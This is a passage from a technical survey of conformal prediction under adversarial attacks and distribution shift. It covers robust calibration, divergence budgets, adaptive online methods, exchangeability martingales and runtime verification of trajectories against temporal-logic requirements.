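Their algorithm starts with two shares whose product is 1 − α, such as 95% of examples and 94.7% of perturbations for a 90% target. The defender draws many perturbations of each calibration example and takes the 94.7% quantile of their scores. The threshold is the 95% quantile of these values across examples. With probability 95%, a new example's own 94.7% quantile is at or below the threshold, so at least 94.7% of its perturbations are covered. This gives 90% coverage overall. The proof assumes exact quantiles, so the guarantee is approximate with finite samples.

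If the defender knows the distribution of the perturbations, ordinary conformal prediction can satisfy the coverage condition without this two-step procedure, because adding one random perturbation to each calibration example restores exchangeability. The two-step procedure also controls how the misses are distributed, since it aims to cover most perturbations of most examples.

On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, Ghosh and colleagues obtained prediction sets about 20 labels smaller on average than RSCP's, but they used networks trained only on clean images, which tends to make RSCP's sets large. They also give a correction for when real perturbations follow a somewhat different distribution from those used in calibration. The correction cannot help against an attacker who always picks the worst perturbation, because that behaviour is nothing like random noise.

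### Covering the attacks that people know

Carlevaro, Oneto and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient and Robust Conformal Prediction under a Realistic Threat Model*, still assume an attacker, but one limited to a list of known attacks. They calibrate on the highest score that any listed attack produces for each image, which also closes the gap in Luo and colleagues' game-theoretic defence.

They argue that verification protects against alterations that no practical algorithm could find, since finding the best attack is NP-hard in general. They believe this makes some security claims unfalsifiable, and that certification should address specific, identified threats, as it does in other fields. If someone discovers a new attack, the defender can add it to the list of threats and recalibrate without retraining the network.

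Calling a verified bound unfalsifiable seems too strong, because a single counterexample would refute it. The practical complaint has more force, because VRCP's sets on CIFAR-10 were more than twice the ordinary size at a radius where PGD reduced coverage by only about two percentage points. But even if the best attack is hard to find in general, someone may still find a better one for a particular network. More sophisticated attacks have already broken several popular defences that resisted earlier ones.

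The reported set sizes also call for caution. On CIFAR-100, Carlevaro and colleagues report an average of 4.17 labels per set for their method and 7.82 for ordinary conformal prediction. But they also argue that attacks raise the calibration scores, which means their threshold cannot be lower than the ordinary one. With the same model, calibration data and test images, their sets could not be smaller. Something else must have differed between the two measurements, so the figures do not show that the method provides robustness without enlarging the sets.

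In their other experiments, the size of the sets depended heavily on which attacks were on the list. With a highly robust CIFAR-10 model and an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, sets averaged 2.20 labels when the list contained only DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. They averaged 7.08 when the list contained all the tested attacks. The 8/255 limit is about 30 times the one that Jeary and colleagues verified on the same dataset. On ImageNet at 4/255, with the full list, sets averaged 8.4 labels for a robust model but included all 1,000 for an ordinarily trained one.

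Carlevaro and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not protect against unknown attacks. Coverage may fail from an attack's first use until someone notices it, works out how to reproduce it and recalibrates the predictor.

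## What can be promised when the data drift in an unknown way?

The defences so far assume that an attacker is limited to a small ball around each input or to a list of known attacks. Gradual drift fits neither assumption. When a hospital begins to admit older patients, the mix of scans changes even though nobody has altered any of them. When a new disease appears, the same shadow on a scan may come to mean something else. Any guarantee for such data requires either a limit on how much the whole distribution can change or a supply of true labels that shows how often the predictor misses.

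### A budget for the whole distribution

The simplest measure of change is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between an event's probability under the old distribution and under the new one. If the distance is ρ, the new data look like the old data with a share ρ of the cases replaced by arbitrary ones.

Once the user has computed the threshold, if a new score falls at or below it with probability β under the calibration distribution, it does so with probability at least β − ρ under the new one. Averaged over calibration sets, coverage is therefore at least 1 − α − ρ, and a user who wants 1 − α has to calibrate at 1 − α + ρ. With 99 calibration examples, a 90% target and ρ = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th.

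This correction fails once ρ reaches α, because the stricter target is then 100%. Many real changes are larger than α. In the earlier example of a hospital model, infants made up half of the calibration scans but only 5% of the patients. The total variation distance is then 0.45, even if scans within each age group look the same as before. A user who knows the two shares can correct for the change by weighting the calibration examples, but if the change is unknown, the user can rely only on the budget.

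### Giving old data less weight

When examples arrive in order, recent ones usually resemble the next case more closely. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) uses this by giving calibration example i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and computing the threshold from the weighted scores. In the notation of *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023), the guarantee is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α − Σᵢ w̃ᵢ · TV(Z, Zⁱ), with w̃ᵢ = wᵢ/(1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

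Here TV is the total variation distance, Z is the sequence of calibration examples followed by the new case, and Zⁱ is the same sequence with example i and the new case swapped. If the data are exchangeable, swapping does not change the distribution of the sequence, and the weights do not reduce coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues state the result for data with any joint distribution, provided the user fixes the weights in advance.

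Suppose one independent example arrives each day and the distribution moves by a total variation distance of 0.0005 per day. Swapping the new case with an example from i days ago then changes the distribution of the sequence by at most 2 × 0.0005 × i. With 999 equally weighted examples, the bound on the loss of coverage is 50 percentage points. If the user keeps only the last 99, the bound falls to 5 points, but coverage varies more from one calibration set to another.

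### Limits on how much likelier a case can become

*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) measures the change between the old and new distributions with an f-divergence. This takes the ratio t of each possible case's probability under the new distribution to its probability under the old one, applies a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and averages the result over the old distribution. Setting f(t) = ½(t − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence, which grows quickly when previously rare cases become common.

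The calculation needs only two numbers, the coverage β under the old distribution and the coverage z under the new one. Sorting cases into "covered" and "missed" discards information, and discarding information can never increase an f-divergence. If the divergence between the full distributions is at most ρ, then

β f(z/β) + (1 − β) f((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ ρ.

The worst-case coverage g(β) is the smallest z that satisfies this inequality. For the chi-squared divergence, the left side simplifies to (z − β)²/(2β(1 − β)), so

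g(β) = β − √(2ρβ(1 − β)),

or zero if this is negative. With ρ = 0.01, a predictor calibrated at 90% keeps at least 85.8% coverage, and calibrating at about 93.5% guarantees 90%. The function g is convex, so the bound also holds on average over calibration sets, by the same argument as for RCP1. Total variation distance is the special case f(t) = ½|t − 1|, for which *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) gives g(β) = max(0, β − ρ), in agreement with the direct argument.

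With a chi-squared budget, the calibration target always stays below 100%. In the hospital example the divergence is about 0.41, and calibrating at 99% is enough to guarantee 90% coverage, whereas the total variation budget gave no useful answer. However, the divergence is infinite if the new data contain anything that was impossible before, such as images from a scanner that leaves a new mark on every picture.

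### Small shifts and replaced cases

The new scanner may hardly affect the scores, although every image differs from all earlier ones. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) describes such changes with two parameters. ε is how far every case may move, and ρ is the share of cases that may change arbitrarily. A distribution is within the budget if these two kinds of change, within their limits, could turn the old distribution into it.

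A new score can exceed q + ε only if it belongs to the replaced share ρ or if the original score exceeded q. If the user adds ε to the threshold q, the probability of a miss therefore rises by at most ρ. To guarantee coverage of 1 − α, the user calibrates at 1 − α + ρ and then adds ε to the resulting threshold.

In the example of the 99 photographs, let ρ = 0.02 and ε = 0.03, and suppose the 92nd smallest score is 0.87. The threshold becomes 0.90, so the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.10 instead of 0.15.

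Setting ε = 0 gives the total variation guarantee. Setting ρ = 0 limits the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which is the farthest that any case has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the score also has a known Lipschitz constant, setting ρ = 0 gives the same correction as for Lipschitz networks. The framework thus covers an attacker who slightly alters every image while the population also changes.

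Aolaritei and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits and ImageNet, adding noise to the images and changing up to 5% of the labels. They set ρ to the share of changed labels, but found the estimated Lipschitz constant too loose and used 2 instead because it worked. Coverage stayed above 90%, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for a constant chosen by trial.

### Where does the budget come from?

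Cauchois and colleagues show that coverage can fall short of its target even without a dramatic change in the data. Other researchers had built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by carefully repeating the original procedures. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images, against a target of 95%, and 80% of the new ImageNet images, against a target of 90%.

To choose ρ, Cauchois and colleagues search the calibration data for regions that the predictor covers badly, such as all inputs on one side of a plane. Each region must contain a minimum share of the data. They raise the threshold until coverage is adequate in these regions too, then use the corresponding ρ. The resulting sets had higher coverage on the new images and were not much larger. The method assumes that future changes will resemble variation already present in the data, and they call it a heuristic.

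Robust intervals can restore average coverage even when the shift exceeds the budget ρ. In a test on nine regression datasets with ρ fixed at 0.01, they did so on five datasets where the ordinary intervals had failed, although the measured divergences on those five ranged from 0.02 to 3.65. The theorem does not cover shifts that large, so it cannot explain the result. The shifts were probably less harmful than the worst shift of the same size.

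In *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) criticize total variation distance for ignoring where the scores have changed. A large change among very low scores doesn't affect coverage, which depends only on how many scores cross the threshold. They instead use the ordinary Wasserstein distance W, the average distance scores have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the density of the calibration scores never exceeds L, coverage changes by at most √(2LW).

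This bound can also be pessimistic. Suppose the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so L = 1, and W = 0.005. If every score rises by 0.005, coverage falls by half a percentage point. The bound allows for a drop of 10 points, because in the worst case only the 10% of scores just below the threshold move, and they rise by 0.05 on average, which is enough for all of them to cross it.

Xu and colleagues reduce the distance instead of only allowing for it. They weight the calibration examples to correct for changes in the inputs, and train the model so that its scores have similar distributions across several source populations. On six datasets, this reduced the gap between actual and target coverage to 3.2%, and the prediction sets were 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case method. The new population must be a mixture of the source populations, and the method allows a small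 coverage gap instead of guaranteeing the target. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) similarly separates changes in the inputs from changes in how labels depend on them, so that a worst-case budget need not apply equally to both.

Using a finer distance still requires a value for it. In *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics*, Paul and Kuchibhotla (2026) bound the loss of coverage with a version of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which compares only the probabilities that scores fall within intervals and is never larger than total variation. But they call the practical use of such corrections in conformal prediction "debatable", because more calibration data does not bring the two distributions closer.

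Unlabelled new inputs can show that the mix of patients has changed, but not that the same scan now tends to have a different label. Measuring the second change requires labelled new cases, and a user with enough of them could calibrate on them instead. Aolaritei and colleagues' most realistic test used animal photographs from camera traps at new locations. Sets of about 7 of the 182 possible labels were enough for 90% coverage, but the researchers found the right values of ε and ρ by measuring coverage on the labelled test images. They leave estimating the two parameters without such labels to future work.

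### Correcting the threshold after every case

If the true label becomes known soon after each prediction, the user can do without a budget. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep a working error rate αₜ, which starts at the target α. At step t, they compute the threshold from past scores as if the target were αₜ. When the label arrives, they set

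αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is a positive step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

The proof needs no assumption about the data. If αₜ falls below 0, the method returns every possible answer, so it cannot miss and αₜ has to rise. If αₜ exceeds 1, the method returns an empty set, which always misses, and αₜ has to fall. The working rate therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the updates over T steps gives

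αT₊₁ − α₁ = γ(αT − number of misses),

and since the left side is bounded, so is the difference between the number of misses and its target. Dividing by γT gives

|miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the right side is 181/T, which is about 18 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 0.2 points after 100,000. Most of this margin allows for sets that are too cautious. Misses above the target number lower αₜ, which can fall by only 0.105 in total, so there can never be more than 21 of them. After 1,000 steps, the miss rate is therefore at most 12.1%.

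Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of share prices, using the last 1,250 trading days to set each threshold. With a fixed working rate, coverage for the mortgage company Fannie Mae fell sharply during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive rate, coverage over two-year windows stayed about as close to 90% as it would if misses were independent random events. They present results for four shares, chosen because the fixed method failed on them, but the adaptive method did well on all 12 they examined.

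They also predicted county vote totals in the 2020 US presidential election, ordering the counties by time zone to imitate the order in which results arrive. The fixed method lost coverage whenever the time zone changed, while the adaptive method's coverage stayed near 90%.

The choice of score still affects how stable coverage is. When Gibbs and Candès used the plain error in predicted volatility as the score, instead of dividing that error by the predicted volatility, coverage swung much more widely, because the typical size of the plain error changes with the market.

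### What a long-run average allows

The adaptive method guarantees coverage only on average over the stream of data, not for the next case. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore describes the guarantee as weaker than the usual one. Misses can cluster just after a change, when the user most needs the prediction sets. If αₜ has to fall from 0.1 to 0.01 after a sudden shift, this takes about 20 misses, and more if there are hits in between.

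Useless sets can satisfy the guarantee too. A predictor that ignores the data and returns nine full sets followed by one empty set misses exactly 10% of the time on every sequence. The adaptive method behaves much like this when its step size γ is very large. With γ = 10, a miss is followed by nine full sets, and an ordinary set that contains the truth is followed by an empty one. The bound improves as γ grows, to about 0.1 percentage points after 1,000 steps, so it cannot be used to choose γ.

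With a small γ, the sets stay steady but adapt slowly to drift. Gibbs and Candès analyse this trade-off in a model where the environment moves at random between several states. They find that the best γ grows with the square root of the typical change per step. Even with no drift and exact score quantiles, their bound for γ = 0.005 allows a root-mean-square difference of about 5 percentage points between the coverage at a single step and the target.

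Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, rule out the trick with full and empty sets by requiring correct coverage among the steps that used each particular threshold, and also within groups of inputs that the user chooses in advance. These groups may overlap. A predictor that sometimes returns empty sets fails because coverage on those steps is zero. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses the term "multivalid" for this combination of requirements. The guarantee still applies to a long sequence of predictions rather than to the next one.

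### The price of small sets

Srinivas (2025), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees*, studies how small the prediction sets can be on an arbitrary sequence. Each day the algorithm chooses an interval between 0 and 1 and then receives a number. Srinivas compares its intervals with the shortest fixed interval that would have covered a share 1 − α of the numbers, which can be computed only afterwards.

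If the numbers come in random order, an algorithm can match the length of this interval with high probability, and its expected coverage falls short of 1 − α by an amount that shrinks to zero. On arbitrary sequences this is impossible. An algorithm whose intervals are at most μ times as long as the best fixed one may have to miss about

αT · log(1/w)/log(μ)

times, up to a constant factor, where w is the smallest interval length that matters. For w = 0.001 and μ = 5, this is about 4.3 times the intended number of misses, before the constant.

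When a number falls outside its interval, the algorithm cannot distinguish one of the few misses it is allowed from the first sign that the data are spreading out. This ambiguity can recur at each larger scale, and there are log(1/w)/log(μ) scales. Srinivas gives a simple algorithm that matches the lower bound. It keeps its current interval until that interval has missed too many of the past numbers, then takes the shortest interval that has not and stretches it by a factor of μ.

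No single algorithm is best in both settings. An algorithm that keeps its intervals reasonably short on every sequence must make too many misses, by a factor that depends on μ, w and α, on some sequences of independent draws. Srinivas also shows that earlier online methods, including that of Gibbs and Candès, cannot guarantee short intervals in this sense.

### When most labels never arrive

Adaptive conformal inference requires feedback after each step on whether the prediction set contained the true value. This feedback is readily available for share prices, but not for a program whose decisions nobody checks. Gibbs and Candès list delayed labels and labels that arrive in batches as open problems. Later methods handle some weaker forms of feedback, such as labels that arrive only occasionally, labels revealed only when the set contains them, and reports of whether the set contained the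 label that an adversary may have falsified.

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) goes further and assumes that the user never learns the outcome of any prediction. At each step, the system either returns a prediction set or asks for the true label, for example by passing the case to a human expert. Its algorithm, OCPQ, works as follows.

1. With probability T^(−1/3), ask for the label instead of predicting.
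2. When a label arrives, work out which thresholds on a fixed list would have covered it. Give each of these a reward, with a larger reward for a stricter threshold and at least β for the most generous one, which always covers. The others get nothing.
3. At all other steps, choose a threshold at random, strongly favouring those with a high estimated total reward.

The algorithm chooses at random when to ask for a label, so the labelled cases represent the whole sequence and can be used to estimate how every threshold would have performed. The most generous threshold receives a reward of β at every step, so an algorithm that does nearly as well as the best fixed threshold must average nearly β per step. Its reward is at most 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss or a query. Its expected coverage is therefore at least β minus its average shortfall against the best fixed threshold, and that shortfall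 shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3).

With 100 thresholds on the list, the bound of Skalse and colleagues implies a coverage shortfall of at most 5.3 percentage points after a million steps, 1% of which are queries. After 1,000 steps, the bound is 53 points, which guarantees little, even though 10% of the steps are queries. These figures count every query as a miss, so coverage among the actual predictions is higher. The proof assumes that the adversary fixes the whole sequence in advance, so it does not cover one who reacts to the system's decisions, as an attacker on a language model monitor might.

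### Betting against exchangeability

A user may prefer to keep ordinary prediction sets and watch for signs that the data have changed. Conformal martingales, which Vovk, Gammerman and Ilia Nouretdinov introduced in 2003, do this with a series of imaginary bets. The user starts with a capital of 1 and repeats three steps.

1. When a label arrives, compute the case's score and the share p of all scores so far, including this one, that are at least as high. Break ties at random, in a way that makes p uniform between 0 and 1 for exchangeable data.
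2. Multiply the capital by b(p), where b is a betting function chosen beforehand. It is never negative, and its average over the values of p from 0 to 1 is 1.
3. Raise an alarm if the capital reaches 100.

If the data are exchangeable, the values of p are also independent of each other, so every bet is fair. A gambler who starts with 1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 (Ville's inequality), so the probability of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the test runs.

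Suppose the user bets that high scores will become more common. The capital doubles when a score is in the top tenth and is multiplied by 8/9 otherwise. If drift puts 20% of new scores in the top tenth, the coverage of a 90% predictor has fallen to about 80%. The capital then grows by about 4.5% per case and reaches 100 after roughly 100 cases. By then, the predictor has made about ten more misses than it should have.

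The test takes much longer to detect drift that starts late. While the data are exchangeable, this bet loses about 3.6% of the capital per case, and after 1,000 such cases it would take more than 900 drifted ones to raise an alarm. The drifted cases also join the past scores, so new ones gradually stop looking unusual and the capital may never reach 100. The user can restart the bet at regular intervals, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. Splitting the initial capital among bets that start on different dates keeps the 1% limit on false alarms, but each bet starts with less.

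The absence of an alarm doesn't prove that coverage still holds. The betting function may be designed for a different kind of change, and an attacker who knows the function can avoid changes that would trigger the alarm. A test that uses only inputs needs no labels, but it cannot detect a change in what the labels mean.

An alarm does not provide a new threshold or correct the sets the user has already relied on. It also does not show that coverage has fallen, since drift towards easier cases breaks exchangeability too. The user needs labelled examples from the new population to restore a guarantee.

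### Recalibrating with a small new sample

New labels are often scarce, and an old model calibrated on a few of them may produce sets that are too small for the cases it now handles badly. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) split the new labelled data into two parts. They train an audit model on the first part to predict whether the old model's answer is right for a given input, which is easier than retraining the old model. They calibrate on the second part.

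With two possible labels, the audit model's estimate directly replaces the old model's confidence. If the old model chooses "healthy" with 99% confidence, but the audit model estimates only a 70% chance that this is right, the score uses 70% for "healthy" and 30% for "ill". Marginal coverage holds however bad the audit model is, because the second part of the sample is exchangeable with future cases from the new population. Splitting the sample leaves fewer labelled cases for calibration.

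A second version groups inputs by the audit model's estimate and guarantees coverage within each group. But the groups that matter are defined by the old model's true reliability. For these, the guaranteed coverage is lower by up to (1 + α) times the share of inputs that the audit model puts in the wrong group, divided by the true group's share of inputs. If the old model is unreliable on 30% of inputs and the audit model misplaces 3% of all inputs, the method guarantees only 79% coverage in the unreliable group when the target is 90% (α = 0.1).

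The shift can be of any kind, but it must end before the user collects the new sample. If the population keeps changing, the calibration examples and the next case are no longer exchangeable, and the user needs another sample.

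## How can one bound the future path of a random system?

A self-driving car must predict where a pedestrian might be at every moment of the next few seconds. The pedestrian's path is a trajectory, a sequence of states (here, positions) at successive time steps, and the car needs a prediction region that contains all of it. Adaptive conformal inference limits the miss rate over a long stream of predictions, but it allows several misses in a row, which could all happen during one street crossing. Researchers who can record many separate runs of a system can get a guarantee for each new path as a whole.

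### Whole paths as calibration examples

States along one path are not exchangeable, because each depends on the one before it and predictions usually get worse further into the future. But if researchers record n pedestrians independently and under the same conditions, the n whole paths and the next one are exchangeable, however strongly the positions within each path depend on each other. Each calibration example is then a whole path, so an hour-long recording of one pedestrian at eight positions per second counts as one example, not 28,800.

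A predictor observes the start of a path and predicts the next T states. Let eₜ be the distance between the predicted and true states at step t. For any one step, ordinary conformal prediction uses n calibration errors to compute a radius, and the new error is at most that radius with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee applies to each step separately, not to the whole path. With 20 steps and a 10% miss rate at each, at least one error would exceed its radius in 88% of paths if the errors were independent. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) notes that errors at different steps can depend on each other in any way, and offers two remedies.

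One remedy is to split the permitted error over the steps. The probability of a miss somewhere on the path is at most the sum of the probabilities of a miss at each step (the union bound). If each of the T radii holds with probability at least 1 − α/T, they all hold with probability at least 1 − α. For 20 steps and a total error of 10%, each step may miss only 0.5% of the time, which requires at least 199 calibration trajectories. The sum is exact only if misses at different steps always happen on different paths. Misses tend to occur together on the same path. For example, a pedestrian who turns unexpectedly stays far from the predicted path, and the union bound counts that turn many times.

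The other remedy is to reduce each trajectory to a single score, the weighted maximum error

R = max(a₁e₁, …, a_T e_T),

with a positive weight aₜ for each step. R is at or below a threshold q exactly when eₜ ≤ q/aₜ at every step, so one ordinary threshold bounds the whole path. A 90% guarantee then needs only 9 calibration trajectories, however many steps the path has.

### Choosing the weights

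With equal weights, the region has the same radius at every step, set by the largest errors. If errors reach 0.2 metres at the first step and 2 metres at the last, the radius is about 2 metres throughout. Larger weights on the early steps would shrink the region there. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for choosing the weights.

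1. Set aside some of the calibration trajectories. On these, find the weights, adding up to 1, that minimize the (1 − α) quantile of R.
2. Fix the weights and compute R for each of the remaining calibration trajectories.
3. Compute the threshold q from these scores as usual. The region at step t is a ball of radius q/aₜ around the predicted state.

The first step needs separate data because the score must be chosen without using the calibration examples. The weights must sum to a fixed number because halving them all would halve q without changing any radius. Under this constraint, minimizing q is equivalent to minimizing the harmonic mean of the radii, which depends mostly on the smallest ones. The method therefore favours tight regions at the early steps, where predictions are good, over tight regions at the late ones.

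Cleaveland and colleagues tested this on simulated pedestrians, predicting 20 positions over 2.5 seconds with a 95% target. They had 646 trajectories for calibration and used 50 of them to choose the weights, which took about 0.2 seconds. Over 100 random splits of the data, the regions contained the whole path 95.6% of the time on average. Splitting the error gave 99.5% coverage and much larger regions. For the altitude of a simulated F-16 fighter jet over 25 steps, coverage was 95.3% with the weights and 99.3% with the split error.

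The excess coverage comes from the extreme quantiles that splitting requires. Splitting a total miss rate of 5% over 20 steps allows each step to miss 0.25% of the time. With about 600 calibration trajectories, the conformal bound at each step is then the largest calibration error at that step, so one badly predicted pedestrian can inflate the region for everyone. Cleaveland and colleagues saw a larger improvement for the pedestrians than for the jet, and suggest this is because the pedestrians' errors have a longer tail.

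### Checking a requirement during a run

Engineers often care less about where a system will be than about whether it will meet a requirement, such as staying above a safe altitude. Offline verification checks this before deployment, over all possible runs. But a system that is safe in 99% of runs may currently be in one of the other 1%. Runtime verification uses observations of the current run to judge the rest of it. In their survey, Lindemann and colleagues recommend combining the two.

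Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for such requirements. Its basic statements compare a quantity with a limit, and engineers combine them with "and", "or", "not" and time terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Each requirement has a satisfaction measure, a number that is positive when a path meets the requirement and negative when it violates it. For "the altitude is always at least 750 metres during the next 2 seconds", the measure is the lowest altitude in those 2 seconds minus 750, so a lowest altitude of 790 metres gives a measure of 40. The measure is the smallest value among the parts for "always" and "and", and the largest for "eventually" and "or". "Not" reverses the sign.

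*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) gives two algorithms. The direct one applies conformal prediction to the satisfaction measure itself.

1. For each calibration trajectory, predict the rest of the path from its observed start. The score is the measure of the predicted path minus the measure of the true path, so it is large when the prediction was too optimistic.
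2. Compute the threshold q from these scores.
3. In the current run, predict the rest of the path and approve the run if its predicted measure exceeds q.

With probability at least 1 − α, the true measure is at least the predicted measure minus q. If the requirement changes, the engineers must recalculate the scores but can keep the same predictor.

The indirect algorithm first computes a ball around each predicted state, splitting the error over the steps. It then finds the lowest satisfaction measure that any path through these balls could have, and approves the run if this is positive. It rewrites the requirement without "not", because "not" reverses the sign of the measure and would turn a lower limit into an upper one. The indirect algorithm needs more data and is more cautious, but it shows which part of a requirement is at risk and when, which an engineer could use to change the plan.

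Lindemann and colleagues tested both algorithms on the altitude requirement above, using a simulated F-16 performing a manoeuvre to avoid the ground. With a horizon of 200 time steps and α at 5%, the direct method needs at least 19 calibration trajectories and the indirect method needs 3,999. They had 5,680, which was still few enough that the indirect method again used the largest calibration error at every step. The direct method's lower limit held on 96 of 100 test runs. Neither method approved a run that violated the requirement, but the indirect method's estimates were visibly more pessimistic.

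They also tested two controllers that steer a simulated car through a long left turn. The simulator runs in real time, so they collected only 200 calibration trajectories and used only the direct method. One requirement was that the car stay close to the centre of the lane after the first 10 seconds. The lower limit held on 95 of 100 test runs for each controller. The monitor approved one run that violated the requirement. The controller in that run had learned by imitating an expert.

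Lindemann and colleagues state in their theorem that if the predicted measure exceeds q, and the run is therefore approved, the path meets the requirement with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee does not hold for the approved runs alone, as is true of any group of cases that a user selects by its results. The proof limits only the share of all runs that are both approved and in violation.

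The guarantee also covers only a single check, made at a time fixed in advance. By the union bound, a monitor that repeats the check at ten moments of a run could make at least one error in up to 50% of runs. Using the largest of the ten scores as the trajectory's score would solve this, just as taking the maximum over steps does for a single prediction.

### When the simulator differs from reality

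Engineers usually calibrate on simulated runs, but the real system behaves somewhat differently. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) handles this by assuming a limit on the f-divergence between the distributions of simulated and real trajectories. Since a score depends only on the trajectory, the same limit holds for the scores, and the user can apply the usual correction to either algorithm.

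In one test, the noise in an F-16's paths had a standard deviation of 3 in the calibration data and 3.5 in the test data. With a budget of 0.142 in total variation distance, the correction raised the calibration target from 80% to about 94.2%. The direct method reached 80% coverage with the correction and fell short without it. Even this modest change in noise rules out a 90% target, because the budget exceeds the permitted miss rate of 10%.

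The paper also improves the indirect algorithm by replacing the split error with a maximum. It uses simpler weights than Cleaveland and colleagues, dividing the error at each step by the largest error at that step on separate trajectories, such as those used for training. Another variant drops the balls and takes the maximum over the individual conditions in the requirement, so a sideways error no longer enlarges the margin when the requirement concerns only altitude. In the F-16 test, both variants exceeded 80% coverage even without the correction for shift, because they are more cautious than the direct method.

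*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* extends these algorithms to drone swarms. It uses a richer logic that can also express requirements on the links between drones, such as how long a message may take. One example of a shift is a drone that deliberately departs from the common control strategy. The guarantee covers this case only if the drone's effect on the swarm's trajectories stays within the budget.

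### Regions for every starting point

The methods so far start from an observed run. To check a design before any run, an engineer needs a region that contains the system's future states for a set of possible starting points. Computing such a region is called reachability analysis. Classical methods require equations for the system and guarantee that the region contains every possible state. When the system is too complex for these methods, conformal prediction can provide a region that contains the trajectory with a stated probability.

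Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2025), in *PCA-DDReach*, build on an earlier method of theirs, which works as follows.

1. Simulate many trajectories and train a neural network, the surrogate model, to predict the path from the starting state.
2. Use a neural network verifier to compute a region that contains every path the surrogate can produce from the permitted starting states.
3. On new trajectories, compute the weighted maximum of the surrogate's errors over all time steps and all state variables. The conformal threshold defines a box that contains all the errors of a new trajectory with the chosen probability.
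4. Enlarge the surrogate's region by this box.

A true path is the surrogate's path plus the error. The verifier's region always contains the surrogate's path, and the box contains the error with the chosen probability, so the enlarged region contains the true path with at least that probability.

In the earlier method, the box is centred on zero and its sides are parallel to the axes of the state variables, which makes it larger than necessary when errors are correlated. Suppose two errors each range from −1 to 1 but never differ by more than 0.1. A box with sides parallel to the axes has an area of 4. A box turned by 45 degrees can be 2.83 long and 0.14 wide, with an area of 0.4. Hashemi and colleagues choose the orientation by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. They centre the box on the average error and scale each side by the largest error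 in that direction. They make all these choices using the training trajectories, not the calibration trajectories.

They also replace the single large surrogate with many small networks, each predicting one segment of the path directly from the starting state. Errors then do not build up from one segment to the next, and the networks are often small enough for an exact verifier to handle.

The first test used a simulated quadcopter with 12 state variables, such as position, velocity and tilt. Hashemi and colleagues computed regions with a 99.99% guarantee from 20,000 calibration trajectories, and these regions were tighter than the earlier method's. At this level, the threshold is one of the two largest scores, so the size of the regions depends on the one or two most extreme trajectories.

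Another test used a car's powertrain with 27 state variables over 4,000 time steps, so each trajectory's score was the largest of 108,000 errors. The target coverage was 95%, which allowed a 5% miss rate. A total variation budget for the difference between simulation and reality took up 4%, leaving 1% for misses in the simulation. Splitting that 1% over 4,000 steps would require at least 399,999 calibration trajectories, but Hashemi and colleagues used 10,000. Computing the error box took about two and a half minutes.

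### Known dynamics and uncertain perception

Engineers often know how a vehicle moves but not how well its camera works, so they can use conformal prediction for the camera's errors alone and calculate everything else exactly. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) covers systems in which a neural network estimates the state from an image and a fixed controller acts on the estimate. The paper derives limits on the estimation error that hold along the whole trajectory with probability at least 1 − α. A reachability tool then computes every state the system could reach if the errors stay within these limits. The system can leave this region only if some error exceeds its limit, which has probability at most α.

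The size of the prediction region depends on how its limits vary. The method of Cleaveland and colleagues would set a separate limit for each time step. Waite and colleagues observe that perception errors usually depend more on the state than on the time. For example, a camera blurs at high speed regardless of when that speed occurs. They therefore divide the possible states into M regions and give each its own limit. A trajectory's score for a region is its largest perception error while inside that region, and each region gets an equal share, α/M, of the permitted error probability α. This is again a union bound, but over a few regions instead of many time steps. A weighted maximum over the regions could in principle avoid splitting α here too.

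A genetic algorithm chooses the boundaries by combining and randomly altering candidate solutions and keeping the best. It searches for small limits and gives most weight to states the system visits often and early, because an early error affects everything that follows.

The test case was the mountain car, a standard control problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The network estimated the car's position from a blurred image, and the controller received the exact speed. The table shows the widest region over 90 time steps with a 95% guarantee. For comparison, the distance from the start to the goal is about 0.95.

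| How the error limit varies | Widest region | Average computing time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| One limit for everything | 0.939 | 1,066 |
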